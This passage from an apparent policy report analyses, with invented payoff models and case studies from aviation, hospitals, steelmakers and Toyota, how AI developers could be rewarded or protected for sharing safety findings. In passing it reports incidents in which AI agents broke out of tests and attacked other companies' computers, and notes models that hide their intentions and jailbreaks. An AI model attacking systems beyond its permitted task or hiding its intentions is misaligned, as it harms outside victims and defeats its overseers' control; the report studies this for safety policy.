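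They believed that the 30 replies gave an honest picture of the group, but the sample is small. The 77% represents about 23 people. Even if those who replied were typical of the membership, the share of all members who saw an advantage could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The people most likely to win may also have been the least likely to answer questions about their methods. Most of those who replied were beginners, so the survey gives better evidence about people with little to reveal than about serious contenders. The evidence about the contenders comes mainly from Singh and the winners.

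The two-developer game helps show which parts of the study apply to AI. Let *r* be the value of any reward a developer gets for sharing. A developer that shares gains *s* + *r* and loses *c* + *e*, so sharing is its better choice, whatever its rival does, when *r* > *c* + *e* − *s*. With the invented numbers used earlier (*s* = 2, *c* = 3 and *e* = 2), the reward has to be worth more than 3.

A code breaker gained almost nothing from a rival's progress (s) and ran almost no risk of a lawsuit over a hint (e), so the reward only had to exceed the competitive cost, c. Praise could be enough for an easy fact, but probably not for the key to the last code. Similarly, AI developers have studied misbehaviour jointly but kept their most useful methods to themselves.

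In some ways AI developers have more reason to share than the code breakers had. Several of them can prosper at once, and each benefits if the others avoid a disaster. They also expect to deal with one another for years, so a sense of obligation has time to grow. But they have to worry about lawsuits and regulators, and their market shares are worth far more than £10,000. An engineer at Google may also need permission to answer the kind of question that a member of the discussion group could answer on impulse.

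### Rewards for a developer and for its employees

Because of that need for permission, a reward has to be worth something to whoever decides. The table applies each of Hall's rewards to a developer and to its staff. The entries are possible rewards, and not all of them exist.

| Hall's reward | What a developer could receive | What its employees could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Economic reward (explicit) | A grant, a prize or a cheaper insurance policy | A bonus or shares |
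| Access to information (explicit) | Other developers' warnings, tests and findings | Advice from specialists at other developers |
| Advancement or security (explicit) | Preference for government contracts, or a promise of future work | Promotion or a longer contract |
| Reputation (soft) | Trust from customers, regulators and job applicants | Credit as an author and respect from other researchers |
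| Personal satisfaction (soft) | Nothing, because a company has no feelings | Pride in having prevented harm or solved a hard problem |

A chief executive who is proud of warning rival developers may approve a disclosure that loses the company money. But that pride is personal, and it may disappear when somebody else takes the job or investors object.

A reward can also go to the wrong people. At the firm in Hall's 2002 study, the staff who collected knowledge could offer contributors only gratitude and access to more knowledge. They had no say over pay and promotion, which contributors cared about more. A safety team at an AI developer could have the same difficulty. The team may be eager to read what rivals have found, but the lawyers who must approve an exchange have no use for those findings and may take the blame if it goes wrong.

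In the opposite mismatch, employees gain from sharing but their company does not. Rewarding a researcher more for publishing a new training method would increase the pressure to publish without changing the company's reasons to refuse. But if a team wants to hide a mistake that its company is willing to disclose, a bonus for that team could help.

### Reputation that wins contracts

Hall counts reputation as a soft reward but says the boundary is unclear. Careers depend partly on reputation, so Hall suggests that a reward that improves reputation may be a subtler form of career reward. In one example, a member of a university's technical support staff posted impressive answers to a mailing list, hoping that the university's central specialists would respect him more and pay more attention when he needed help. His reputation was a way to gain access to their knowledge, and Hall counts that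 access as an explicit reward.

This difficulty affects nearly every case involving a company, because a company benefits from a good reputation only when people act on it. An employee, by contrast, may enjoy being admired even if no promotion follows.

A reward is explicit if somebody promised it in advance and soft if nobody did, which is a more useful test than whether the reward is tangible. Suppose a government department's bidding rules give extra points to developers that publish their incidents within 30 days. A developer that wins a contract through those points has received an explicit reward. If the rules do not mention disclosure, but officials come to trust a candid developer and later choose it, the contract is a soft reward, even though it might be worth the same amount of money.

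The difference affects what the developer can count on when it decides whether to share. In the invented example, a contract worth 8 that is certain to follow disclosure is well above the 3 that a developer needs to make sharing worthwhile. If officials' goodwill gives it only a one-in-four chance of winning the same contract, the expected value is 2, and the developer would do better to stay silent. Disclosure can also reduce goodwill, because officials might trust the developer less after reading about its failure.

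The department can also set conditions on the points it promises. It could withhold them from a developer whose account omits facts that others need. Customers and officials who only form an impression of the developer may not notice the omission.

Hall calls access to information an explicit reward, even though knowledge is hardly tangible. It meets the same test because two developers can agree beforehand what each will hand over, and each can check whether it has received the other's information.

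### Immunity from punishment

A *safe harbour* is a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used to punish the reporter. It only removes a penalty and leaves the developer no better off than before the failure. Hall's list of rewards does not include such a promise. The nearest match is permission to fail, which Hall counts among the conditions for sharing.

In the two-developer game, a safe harbour lowers the exposure cost e, while a reward adds r to the payoff. A safe harbour that removed the whole exposure cost of 2 would raise the payoff of a developer that shared alone from −3 to −1. A payment of 2 would do the same, so a developer looking only at its total payoff would have no preference between them.

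But a payment can be as large as someone is willing to make it, while immunity is worth at most the punishment it prevents. In this example, even perfect immunity leaves a developer worse off if it shares alone, because it still suffers a competitive loss of 3 and gains only 2 from a safer industry. Real immunity would also leave some of e, since no law can stop customers from reacting badly to the news.

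Immunity and payment also appeal to different developers. A promise not to punish is worth most to a developer with a serious failure to admit, and nothing to one with a harmless but useful finding, such as a better way to monitor agents, because nobody would have punished it for publishing that. A fixed payment for each report is worth the same to both, and might attract mostly reports that are easy and safe to write. For these reasons, it makes sense to treat immunity as a condition that makes sharing less risky, rather than as an explicit or soft reward.

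Hall includes security among the career rewards because people who fear for their jobs may hoard what they know or even sabotage a system for sharing it. But only some forms of job security are explicit rewards. A guarantee of future work is one, because it gives an engineer something new. A promise not to dismiss the engineer for reporting a failure only removes a threat, as a safe harbour does for a company. An engineer who expects a colleague's thanks but fears losing their job may need that promise before any reward has much effect.

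## Payment, and access to what others know

### The price of a finding

Money is the easiest of Hall's rewards to add to the two-developer game, because a payment is worth about the same to any developer. In the invented example, a payment, like any other reward, has to exceed 3.

If a government or foundation pays 4 for each finding, a developer that shares alone gets +1 instead of −3. If its rival shares too, it gets 7, more than the 6 it would get by withholding. Each developer now does better by sharing, whatever the other does. The funder spends 8 and the developers end up with 14 between them, a net gain of 6. The developers would also have gained 6 in total if both had shared without payment. This figure leaves out the benefit to people outside the industry who are spared an accident.

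A single price would suit few findings. In the example, a developer that reveals an attack on everyone's models already breaks even, so nearly all of a payment of 4 would be wasted. Revealing a training method that also improves capability loses the developer 8, so it would refuse the payment. A funder that cannot see developers' costs would therefore buy mostly findings they would have revealed for very little. The funder would also need a strict rule for counting incidents. Anthropic described six runs as three incidents, and a payment per incident would have given it a reason to report six.

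The buyer could also be a rival. A finding is worth 6 to the developer that receives it, and sharing it leaves the sharer a net 3 worse off, so both gain at any price between 3 and 6. But information is hard to sell, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962. Buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they know it, and once they know it they have no reason to pay. OpenAI could hardly have sold its warning about Hugging Face, because describing it to a buyer would have revealed it. A monitoring program is easier to sell, since a rival can try it without seeing how it works.

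### What happens when employers pay for knowledge

The research on paying people to share knowledge concerns employees, and much of it is discouraging. In a survey that Hall cites, Bock and Kim (*Breaking the Myths of Rewards*, 2002) asked employees of four large organisations what they expected to get from sharing. Those who expected better relationships with colleagues, or expected to help the organisation perform better, had a more favourable attitude to sharing, but those who expected a reward did not. In 2005, Bock and other colleagues suggested that external rewards even hinder a favourable attitude.

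These surveys measured how people felt about sharing and what they expected from it. None tested the effect of a bonus by giving it to only some employees, and people can dislike a task yet do it for money. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a large payment would do, particularly to a company, which doesn't have attitudes as an employee does.

A more specific worry is *crowding out*, in which offering people a reward for doing something weakens their own motive to do it. *Knowledge Creation and Sharing in Organisational Contexts* (Lam and Lambermont-Ford, 2008) describes two ways this can happen. Employees may feel that the employer now controls something they used to do freely. Or they may take payment for their effort as a sign that nobody appreciates their skill, and start to treat a favour as a transaction.

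Lam and Lambermont-Ford looked for this effect in other researchers' published case studies. One was about a struggling maker of aerospace simulators that calculated the cost of all its employees' time and tied their rewards to how each project turned out. An employee described a firm structured around "how much it costs for me to sit down with somebody". Staff there shared as little as possible. In another, about a firm of consulting engineers, personal expertise was the main route to promotion, and engineers kept it to themselves. Even those about to retire did so, though they no longer stood to lose a promotion.

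Lam and Lambermont-Ford count both cases as crowding out, but neither firm was paying people to share. Each rewarded something else, so people lost more by sharing. In the two-developer game, this raises c and leaves r at zero. Only the retiring engineers' silence is hard to explain this way. It suggests that the firm had no custom of sharing, but it doesn't show that rewards had destroyed one.

Rewards worked better in firms that used them to recognise good contributions. One large professional firm appraised people partly on the quality of what they added to its database, which could lead to promotion. Another invited selected partners to join a group of experts, who had to keep contributing to stay in it. A person at the firm said that membership had transformed some colleagues who did not normally share their ideas. This is an example of *crowding in*, where a reward strengthens the motives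 people already have. None of these firms paid per item, and money was not the dominant influence in the cases Lam and Lambermont-Ford studied. They also cite research suggesting that purely financial rewards do little unless they are very high.

The evidence on crowding out is limited. *What Money Cannot Buy*, a later study of employees' contributions, says researchers have largely neglected the effect in knowledge sharing, and treats a version of Lam and Lambermont-Ford's work as the exception. That version was based on three case studies.

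*Incentives Can't Buy Me Knowledge* reports a better-controlled test with 623 public employees in 2018. In an imagined situation, the researchers offered some of them appreciation and others a performance appraisal that took sharing into account. Both offers made people more willing to share explicit knowledge, which can be written down, but neither had any effect on their willingness to share knowledge that is hard to put into words. The experiment measured intentions and did not test cash. It still suggests that a reward might do more to encourage the sharing of test logs or lists of commands than of a tester's judgement about which transcripts look wrong.

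Payment can also encourage useless contributions. Lam and Lambermont-Ford describe employees who add just enough to a database to earn the reward. This *pseudo-sharing* raises the number of contributions, but colleagues learn little more than before. The employee in Hall's interviews who submitted a telephone directory did it to escape nagging, and a bonus could tempt people to do the same for money.

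### Would the same happen to a developer?

Pseudo-sharing could easily occur between companies, because it requires only a payment and a recipient who cannot judge quality. A developer could collect the payment of 4 for a long report about a harmless fault and keep a serious one to itself. The funder could wait to pay until rivals have tried the finding and reported whether it helped, but those rivals would be grading a competitor's work.

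Crowding out is less certain. A company takes no pleasure in sharing that a payment could spoil, but its employees may feel a duty to warn others, and that duty can influence what the company decides. Without a fee, a safety researcher can tell executives that a dangerous flaw is everyone's problem. If a fund offers a fee of 1 for such warnings, the finance director can reply that the fee doesn't cover the loss. A small payment might therefore produce fewer warnings than no payment. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, but it is a reason to pay well over 3 or nothing.

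### Deposits

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggest a financial incentive that needs no outside funder. Developers would pay money into a reporting scheme before joining it and get it back in stages for as long as they took part in good faith. They make this proposal in a single sentence and do not say how large the deposit should be or who would judge good faith.

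The table compares one developer's result under a payment of 4 for each finding with its result under a deposit of 4 that it loses if it withholds.

| What happens | No reward | Payment of 4 | Deposit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | +3 | +7 | +3 |
| Only this developer shares | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| Only its rival shares | +6 | +6 | +2 |
| Neither shares | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Once both developers have joined, the deposit makes sharing the better choice as reliably as the payment does, and the amount must exceed 3 in either case. If both developers share, the deposit costs only the use of the money while it is held, whereas the payment costs the funder 8.

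Deposits make it difficult to get developers to join, because the threat of losing a deposit affects only those that have already joined, while a payment attracts new ones. Two developers might both join because each expects a payoff of +3 instead of 0. But if the scheme's findings become public, a third developer can read them without joining or risking a deposit. The deposit therefore works best when outsiders cannot get the findings.

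Returning the money in stages has an advantage that Kolt and colleagues do not discuss. If a developer deposits 12 and gets back 4 after each of three rounds, it has more than 3 at stake every time, including the last. A scheme that returned most of the money early would leave too little to keep a developer honest at the end.

Someone still has to decide whether a developer that reported nothing had nothing to report or was hiding something. Wrongly taking a developer's deposit will discourage others from joining, but if deposits are always returned, they give developers no added reason to report.

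### Bounties for reported flaws

AI companies already pay for one kind of safety knowledge through *bounties*, which are rewards for outsiders who find and report flaws in a company's products. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. In 2025 OpenAI raised its highest bounty for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000.

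Bounties reward people for reporting faults to the company whose product has them. This helps a developer learn of failures it has not noticed, but gives it no reason to tell anyone else. The same jailbreak may work on every developer's models, and the company that paid for the report can fix its own models and leave the others exposed.

Kolt and colleagues would close that gap by including the results of bounty programmes in the information that developers send to one another. A joint bounty could also close it. Several developers would pay into one fund, and a researcher who found a flaw common to their models would report it to all of them at once. Developers lose least by sharing knowledge of these common flaws, so they would not be very reluctant to join. A joint bounty would be little use for incidents like Gemini's break-ins, which happened in private tests that outside researchers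 could not see.

### Exchange that continues

Access to what others know can reward a developer without payment. Open access drew the code breakers to their group but did not make them contribute. To prevent this problem among AI developers, Kolt and colleagues propose a *principle of reciprocity*, under which only developers that contribute information would receive any.

Reciprocity needs more than one round, because a developer can punish cheating only by refusing to share later.

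Suppose two developers exchange findings once every round, and if one ever withholds, the other never shares with it again. Let δ (delta) be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. A developer that is certain of another round and cares about it as much as the present one has a δ of 1. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the exchange will end.

If both always share, each gets b + s − c − e every round, which is 3 in the example. The total value is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats gets b = 6 once, then nothing. Continued sharing is at least as good when

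(b + s − c − e)/(1 − δ) ≥ b

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (c + e − s)/b

The top of that fraction is what a developer loses by sharing, and the bottom is what it would miss if its rival stopped sharing. In the example the fraction is 3/6, so sharing lasts only if each developer gives the next round at least half the weight of this one. At a δ of 0.8, continued sharing is worth 15 and cheating is worth 6. At 0.4, continued sharing is worth only 5, which is less than cheating.

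The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to withhold, both will withhold at any value of δ. For cooperation to start, someone has to risk sharing first.

The same formula shows which knowledge developers could exchange, using the costs from the earlier comparison of findings.

| What the developers exchange each round | (c + e − s)/b | Smallest δ that supports the exchange |
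|---|---|---|
| New attacks that work on everyone's models | 0/6 | 0 |
| Monitoring methods | 3/6 | 0.5 |
| Training methods that also improve capability | 8/6 | None, because δ cannot exceed 1 |
| The same training methods, if each is worth 9 to its recipient | 8/9 | 0.89 |

A cheat loses more from exclusion when the group is bigger. If four developers share everything, a cheat gains 3 now and loses access to three rivals' findings instead of one. The fraction falls to 3/18, so a δ of about 0.17 is enough. With six developers, it falls to 0.1. These figures assume that every other member notices the cheating and refuses to deal with the cheat, and that a developer loses no more by sharing a finding with five rivals than with one.

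### Where the exchange breaks down

A developer far ahead in safety research would refuse a repeated exchange as well as a single one. If its b is only 2, the fraction is 3/2, and no amount of patience will make the exchange worthwhile. Its rivals could offer money as well, or share something else it wants, such as incident records. A leader in safety research can still have gaps in its knowledge, and a weaker rival may have had an accident that the leader has not.

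Contributions are also hard to check, because a developer knows what its rival has told it but not what the rival has left out. If a developer that withholds has a chance q of being caught in any round, the smallest δ that supports sharing in the example becomes 1/(1 + q). This is still 0.5 if withholding is always caught, but it rises to 0.67 if the chance is one in two and 0.91 if it is one in ten.

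Permanent exclusion is a harsh response when an honest mistake can look like cheating. Anthropic missed its fourth break-in while searching for such cases. A partner that discovered the omission first could easily have concluded that Anthropic was hiding it. Developers could instead suspend a suspected cheat for a few rounds, which does less damage after a mistake but also deters real cheats less.

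The exchange may also fail as a race nears its end. In the last round, developers have no future access to lose, so both withhold. If both know which round is the last, they have no reason to share in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, developers don't know when the race will end, but believing it could end soon can have a similar effect. A developer that sees a 60% chance of somebody winning before the next exchange has a δ of at most 0.4, which is too low to sustain sharing in the example. Dangerous findings may be especially valuable at that point, when access to future findings has lost most of its value as a reward. A deposit would still work if enough of it remained.

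Finally, a developer can exclude a rival only from knowledge that isn't public. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face helped every company that read it, including those that had never disclosed anything. Reciprocity rewards developers for sharing information with one another, but also gives them a reason to keep it from independent researchers, smaller companies and the public.

### Steelmakers that traded secrets

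Rival companies have kept such exchanges going in practice. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) describes interviews, mostly by telephone, with managers at eleven American minimill firms, which melt scrap into new steel and compete with one another on cost. The eleven were the four largest firms, six chosen at random, and Quanex, which other firms had named as unusual. Managers at every firm except Quanex said they routinely traded production secrets, sometimes with direct rivals.

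The trading was informal. An engineer with a problem would phone someone at another firm whom he had met at a conference. The other engineer refused if he thought the answer was vital to his firm's competitive position, but helped if it was useful but not crucial and the caller seemed likely to be of use later. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

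Nobody kept accounts, but the firms expected something in return. Bayou Steel decided how much to reveal based on what the other side knew, and the exchange "must be reciprocal". Chaparral let competitors into its plant only if they let Chaparral into theirs. The managers could explain in detail which firms were worth dealing with and why, which persuaded von Hippel that they were trading information rather than carelessly giving it away.

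One engineering team did give away something valuable. Its firm was the only minimill that could roll a particular shape of steel, which brought in an extra $140 a ton. The firm kept the method secret for several years, until production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting. The sales department was furious. An AI developer's lawyers may be worried about a similar loss when they stop engineers from talking to their counterparts elsewhere.

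Quanex said that it had nothing to learn from the other firms, though some of them disagreed. An AI developer that is far ahead, or believes it is, is in the same position. Quanex also considered itself a specialty steel maker and said that secrecy was normal among such firms. Von Hippel's early enquiries in other industries also suggested that trading was widespread among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered-metal parts. Competition alone therefore does not determine whether rivals share.

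*Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (von Hippel, 1986), an earlier version of the study, analyses the trading as a prisoner's dilemma and finds that it makes economic sense only under some conditions. The evidence available at the time roughly agreed with the model.

The study supports the idea of repeated exchange, but the figure of ten firms out of eleven overstates how much rivals told each other. Some managers said they tried not to pass secrets directly to competitors, but accepted that information would leak through the firms they did help. Von Hippel also could not check what managers said about their trading.

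Steelmakers had less to fear from sharing than AI developers do. Advice about a furnace reveals no wrongdoing, so the exposure cost, e, was close to zero. The engineers could also answer a call on their own judgement, because top managers knew about and approved of the trading. The closest equivalent in AI would be letting safety researchers discuss attacks and tests with their counterparts at other developers under general guidelines, without asking a lawyer each time. They would probably still need approval to share an account of an agent breaking into somebody's computers.

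### A customer that could insist

Toyota was a powerful customer that wanted its suppliers to share what they knew. *Creating and Managing a High-Performance Knowledge-Sharing Network* (Dyer and Nobeoka, 2000) describes how Toyota gave suppliers free advice on production and in return expected those it helped to open their plants to others. Toyota also organised suppliers into small groups that worked on one another's factories, and put direct competitors in different groups.

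Toyota kept c low by separating competitors, and its visits to the plants showed who was contributing. Its orders were a further reward, worth far more to most suppliers than any single production method. Organising this was worthwhile for Toyota because it gained whenever any supplier made better or cheaper parts.

AI developers have no such customer. A government that buys from several of them comes closest, and it could require bidders to join an exchange. But putting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in different groups would defeat the purpose, because they most need one another's warnings. Toyota's network is therefore better evidence of what a strong organiser can do than of how rivals will act without one.

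### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 is the nearest thing the AI industry has to a standing exchange. The Forum calls it the first of its kind. All six members take part, and the information has to belong to one of three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the data that a model learns from.
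- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and include details of who might attack and how.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The agreement lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing safety guidance, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. The Forum says it also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

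These limits should reduce the competitive cost. If they cut c from 3 to 1 for a monitoring method, the smallest δ that supports sharing falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. But the limits are hard to enforce because members can't see how rivals use a finding, so members still have good reason to withhold methods that also improve capability.

The three categories fit attacks on models better than models that misbehave on their own. An agent hacking a company during a test could count as evidence of a dangerous capability. A finding that ordinary training had taught a model to hide its intentions is harder to classify, although it might count as a weakness that compromises the model's intended functioning. Nearly all the Forum's examples of flaws and threats involve an outside attacker. Developers lose little by sharing information about such attacks, because they all face the same attackers and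 the victim looks less blameworthy.

After the first year, the Forum described the results as promising, saying that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and had helped produce practical resources against misuse. In its May 2026 account, the Forum gave no example of an improvement and did not say how many findings members had shared or which members had shared them. It also mentioned no minimum contribution and no penalty for members that only received information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members are exchanging information or a few companies are providing most of it.

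The Forum has some reason to be discreet, since details of a jailbreak could help attackers and a list of contributors could embarrass the members who shared least. It could still publish the number of findings in each category, and how many members had changed something as a result, without revealing either.

The break-ins of 2026 offer a limited test of the agreement. All four developers affected by the faulty tests at Irregular belonged to the Forum, yet Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's public announcement, so the agreement had apparently produced no earlier warning that prompted a search. OpenAI's leaders had not understood what their agents were doing and could not have warned anyone, so this does not show that members broke the agreement. Google may have told other members about Gemini's break-ins weeks before it told the public.

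### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more visible exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

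Cross-testing avoids two problems of ordinary exchange. Each company can see whether the other has done its part, because the results are published. Neither has to reveal how it trains its models, so c stays low. The harm from exposure is less predictable, because a competitor decides what to test and publishes what it finds. Publishing together probably reduced that harm, because each company's faults appeared beside the other's.

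In at least this case, Anthropic and OpenAI also kept their safety exchange separate from a commercial dispute. Wired reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude at the start of August, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

Testers who examine a released model cannot discover what happened inside its developer's systems, so neither company could have found the other's message boards or misconfigured tests this way. Cross-testing is therefore a good source of safety findings but a poor substitute for telling rivals about incidents.

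### A joint standards body

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began to plan an organisation that could make such cooperation more regular. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were discussing it before Amodei's September essay. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms.

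The companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. By late September the companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively called the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

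In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 reports that the planned authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what their earlier voluntary promises require, and certify independent auditors. The planners had not agreed on whether it should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's AI testing centre.

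Auditors could help check what members leave out, which is the weakest part of any exchange. If audits raised the chance of catching a withholding developer from one in ten to one in two, the smallest δ that supports sharing in the example would fall from 0.91 to 0.67. The auditors would need access to test records and internal messages, because a certificate based on documents the developer selected would change very little.

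The authority would also need a serious penalty for members that cheat. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is serious because American brokers generally have to belong to deal with the public. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models, though it would lose its certificate and its access to other members' reports, if the authority shares those reports. Stan notes that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

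Membership was just as unsettled in September. 李 reports that the planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Some in the industry worried that the authority would become a barrier to such competitors. Leaving Meta out would also weaken the exchange of warnings, since Meta was one of the four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests.

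Congress was considering a narrower measure at the same time. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. Claims Journal reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but that no AI measure was likely to pass before the end of the year. The Forum's three categories cover loss of control least clearly, so the exemption could make lawyers more comfortable with sharing warnings about it, which matter most.

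## Protection from punishment and duties to report

An antitrust exemption would let developers talk to one another without risking a competition case, but it would not stop a regulator, a state attorney general or an injured company from using what a developer admits. A safe harbour addresses that risk by protecting people from punishment for what they report in good faith. A reporting law instead punishes those who fail to report. Aviation and healthcare have long used both.

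### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly escaped the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

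Anyone who works in aviation can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter for details. They then remove everything that identifies the reporter and return the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing. NASA alerts the authorities to urgent hazards and can add the anonymous version to a public database. ASRS receives around 100,000 reports a year.

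The FAA may still record a violation if it learns of a pilot's mistake in another way. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot reported the mistake to NASA within ten days of making it or becoming aware of it. This protection applies only if the mistake was unintentional and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show the pilot is unqualified.

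Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. NASA, which runs the system, cannot punish an airline or a pilot, and this helped people trust it. They add that a regulator may not want many reports, because a long list of problems can make it look bad.

The people who report to ASRS are mostly individuals, not rival companies. In their longer version, Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for individual workers, including dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude doesn't lose customers to other pilots who read the report, so the competitive cost, c, is close to zero. Protecting the pilot's licence removes most of what the pilot fears about reporting.

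Airlines themselves can use a separate FAA programme for voluntary disclosure. The FAA forgoes a fine if a company reports its own unintentional violation before the agency finds out, stops it at once and carries out a fix that the FAA accepts. An AI developer would need something closer to this programme. Even under it, the airline reports to its regulator and not to its competitors.

### Keeping a hospital's analysis out of court

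A hospital that writes down how it injured a patient creates evidence for the patient's lawyer. Under the US federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send accounts of errors and near misses to *patient safety organisations*, which compare reports from many hospitals and return advice. Courts generally cannot make a hospital hand over the analysis it prepared for such an organisation, or admit it as evidence in a malpractice case. There is a narrow exception for evidence of a crime.

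The law protects the analysis but not the underlying facts, so the patient's lawyer can still obtain the medical record, and the hospital still pays damages if that record proves negligence. If another law requires a report, the hospital also cannot withhold it by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation.

The same rule applied to AI would let a victim's lawyers see the server logs of a break-in but not the safety team's explanation of why the agent attacked. Developers can already get some protection by having lawyers direct an investigation, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. But a company usually loses that protection once it shows the analysis to outsiders, so it has a reason to keep the most useful part secret. The 2005 law, by contrast, protects an analysis even after the hospital has shared it.

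| Scheme | Whom it protects | From what | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's ASRS | Pilots and other individuals | Fines and loss of a licence | Report within ten days; no accident, crime or deliberate violation |
| FAA voluntary disclosure | Airlines and other regulated companies | Fines | Report before the FAA finds out, stop the violation and fix its cause |
| 2005 patient safety law | Hospitals and other healthcare providers | Use of their safety analysis in court | Prepare the analysis for a listed organisation and send it there |

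Hospitals resemble AI developers more than pilots do, because a hospital is an organisation with lawyers, insurers and a reputation. The record of hospitals also shows that people may not report incidents even when they are free to. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They recommend combining voluntary reports with mandatory ones and reports from the public.

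Kolt and colleagues propose protecting AI developers from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". Read narrowly, this resembles the hospital law. Reporting would not leave a developer worse off, but the developer would still be liable for the harm itself.

### What immunity changes between rivals

In the invented example, if a safe harbour cut the exposure cost, e, from 2 to 0, a developer that shared alone would still have a payoff of −1. Immunity helps more when developers exchange findings repeatedly, because it lowers the weight each must give to the next round for sharing to be worthwhile, (c + e − s)/b, from 3/6 to 1/6.

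| What the developers share | Result for a lone sharer, without and with immunity | Smallest δ that supports repeated exchange, without and with immunity |
|---|---|---|
| A new attack that works on everyone's models | 0, +2 | 0, 0 |
| A monitoring method | −3, −1 | 0.5, 0.17 |
| A training method that also improves capability | −8, −6 | None, none |

Immunity also makes an exchange less dependent on catching cheats. If a developer that withholds a monitoring method has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the smallest δ falls from 0.91 to 0.67 once e is zero. Without immunity, the chance of detection would have to rise to one in two to produce the same drop.

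These figures assume that the law can remove the whole exposure cost, e, but customers may still leave. If legal protection removed only half of e, a lone sharer would get −2 and the smallest δ would be 0.33.

### Does immunity protect carelessness?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that developers would have less reason to pay for precautions, which would harm the companies their agents attack. A developer could run dangerous tests without proper monitoring, report each break-in and face no penalty. The objection applies more strongly to developers than to pilots, because a careless pilot risks dying in the crash, whereas the losses from an escaped agent fall mostly on strangers.

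The conditions aviation places on protection from punishment answer part of the objection. Under rules like those of ASRS, OpenAI could not have escaped punishment for the attack on Hugging Face by reporting it, because the attack did real damage and would count as an accident. The rules might have protected a report of the 27 June security alert, and that report would have been far more useful than one about the attack. But it is harder to decide whether a company's failure was unintentional than whether a pilot's was, because the engineers who built a test may not have known about a weakness that their managers had chosen to tolerate.

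The hospital law provides another answer, since victims keep their right to compensation and lose only a document that might never have existed without the protection.

A discount on the penalty can also encourage reporting without rewarding carelessness. Suppose the fine for a break-in is 4, and half of all concealed break-ins come to light anyway. A developer that hides a break-in expects to pay 2, while one that reports it pays 4, so reporting costs an extra 2, the same as e in the example. If the law halves the fine for developers that report, e falls to zero. A developer that reports a break-in still pays 2, the same as it would expect to pay by hiding it.

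Cancelling the whole fine would make confessing cheaper than staying silent by 2, and a developer that shared alone would end up at +1. It would disclose willingly, but it would no longer be fined for its break-ins. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who study the economics of law, developed the general form of this argument in 1994. The right discount depends on how many concealed failures are discovered, which nobody knows for AI. A government that overestimated the number would offer too small a discount, and developers would stay silent.

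### Penalties for silence

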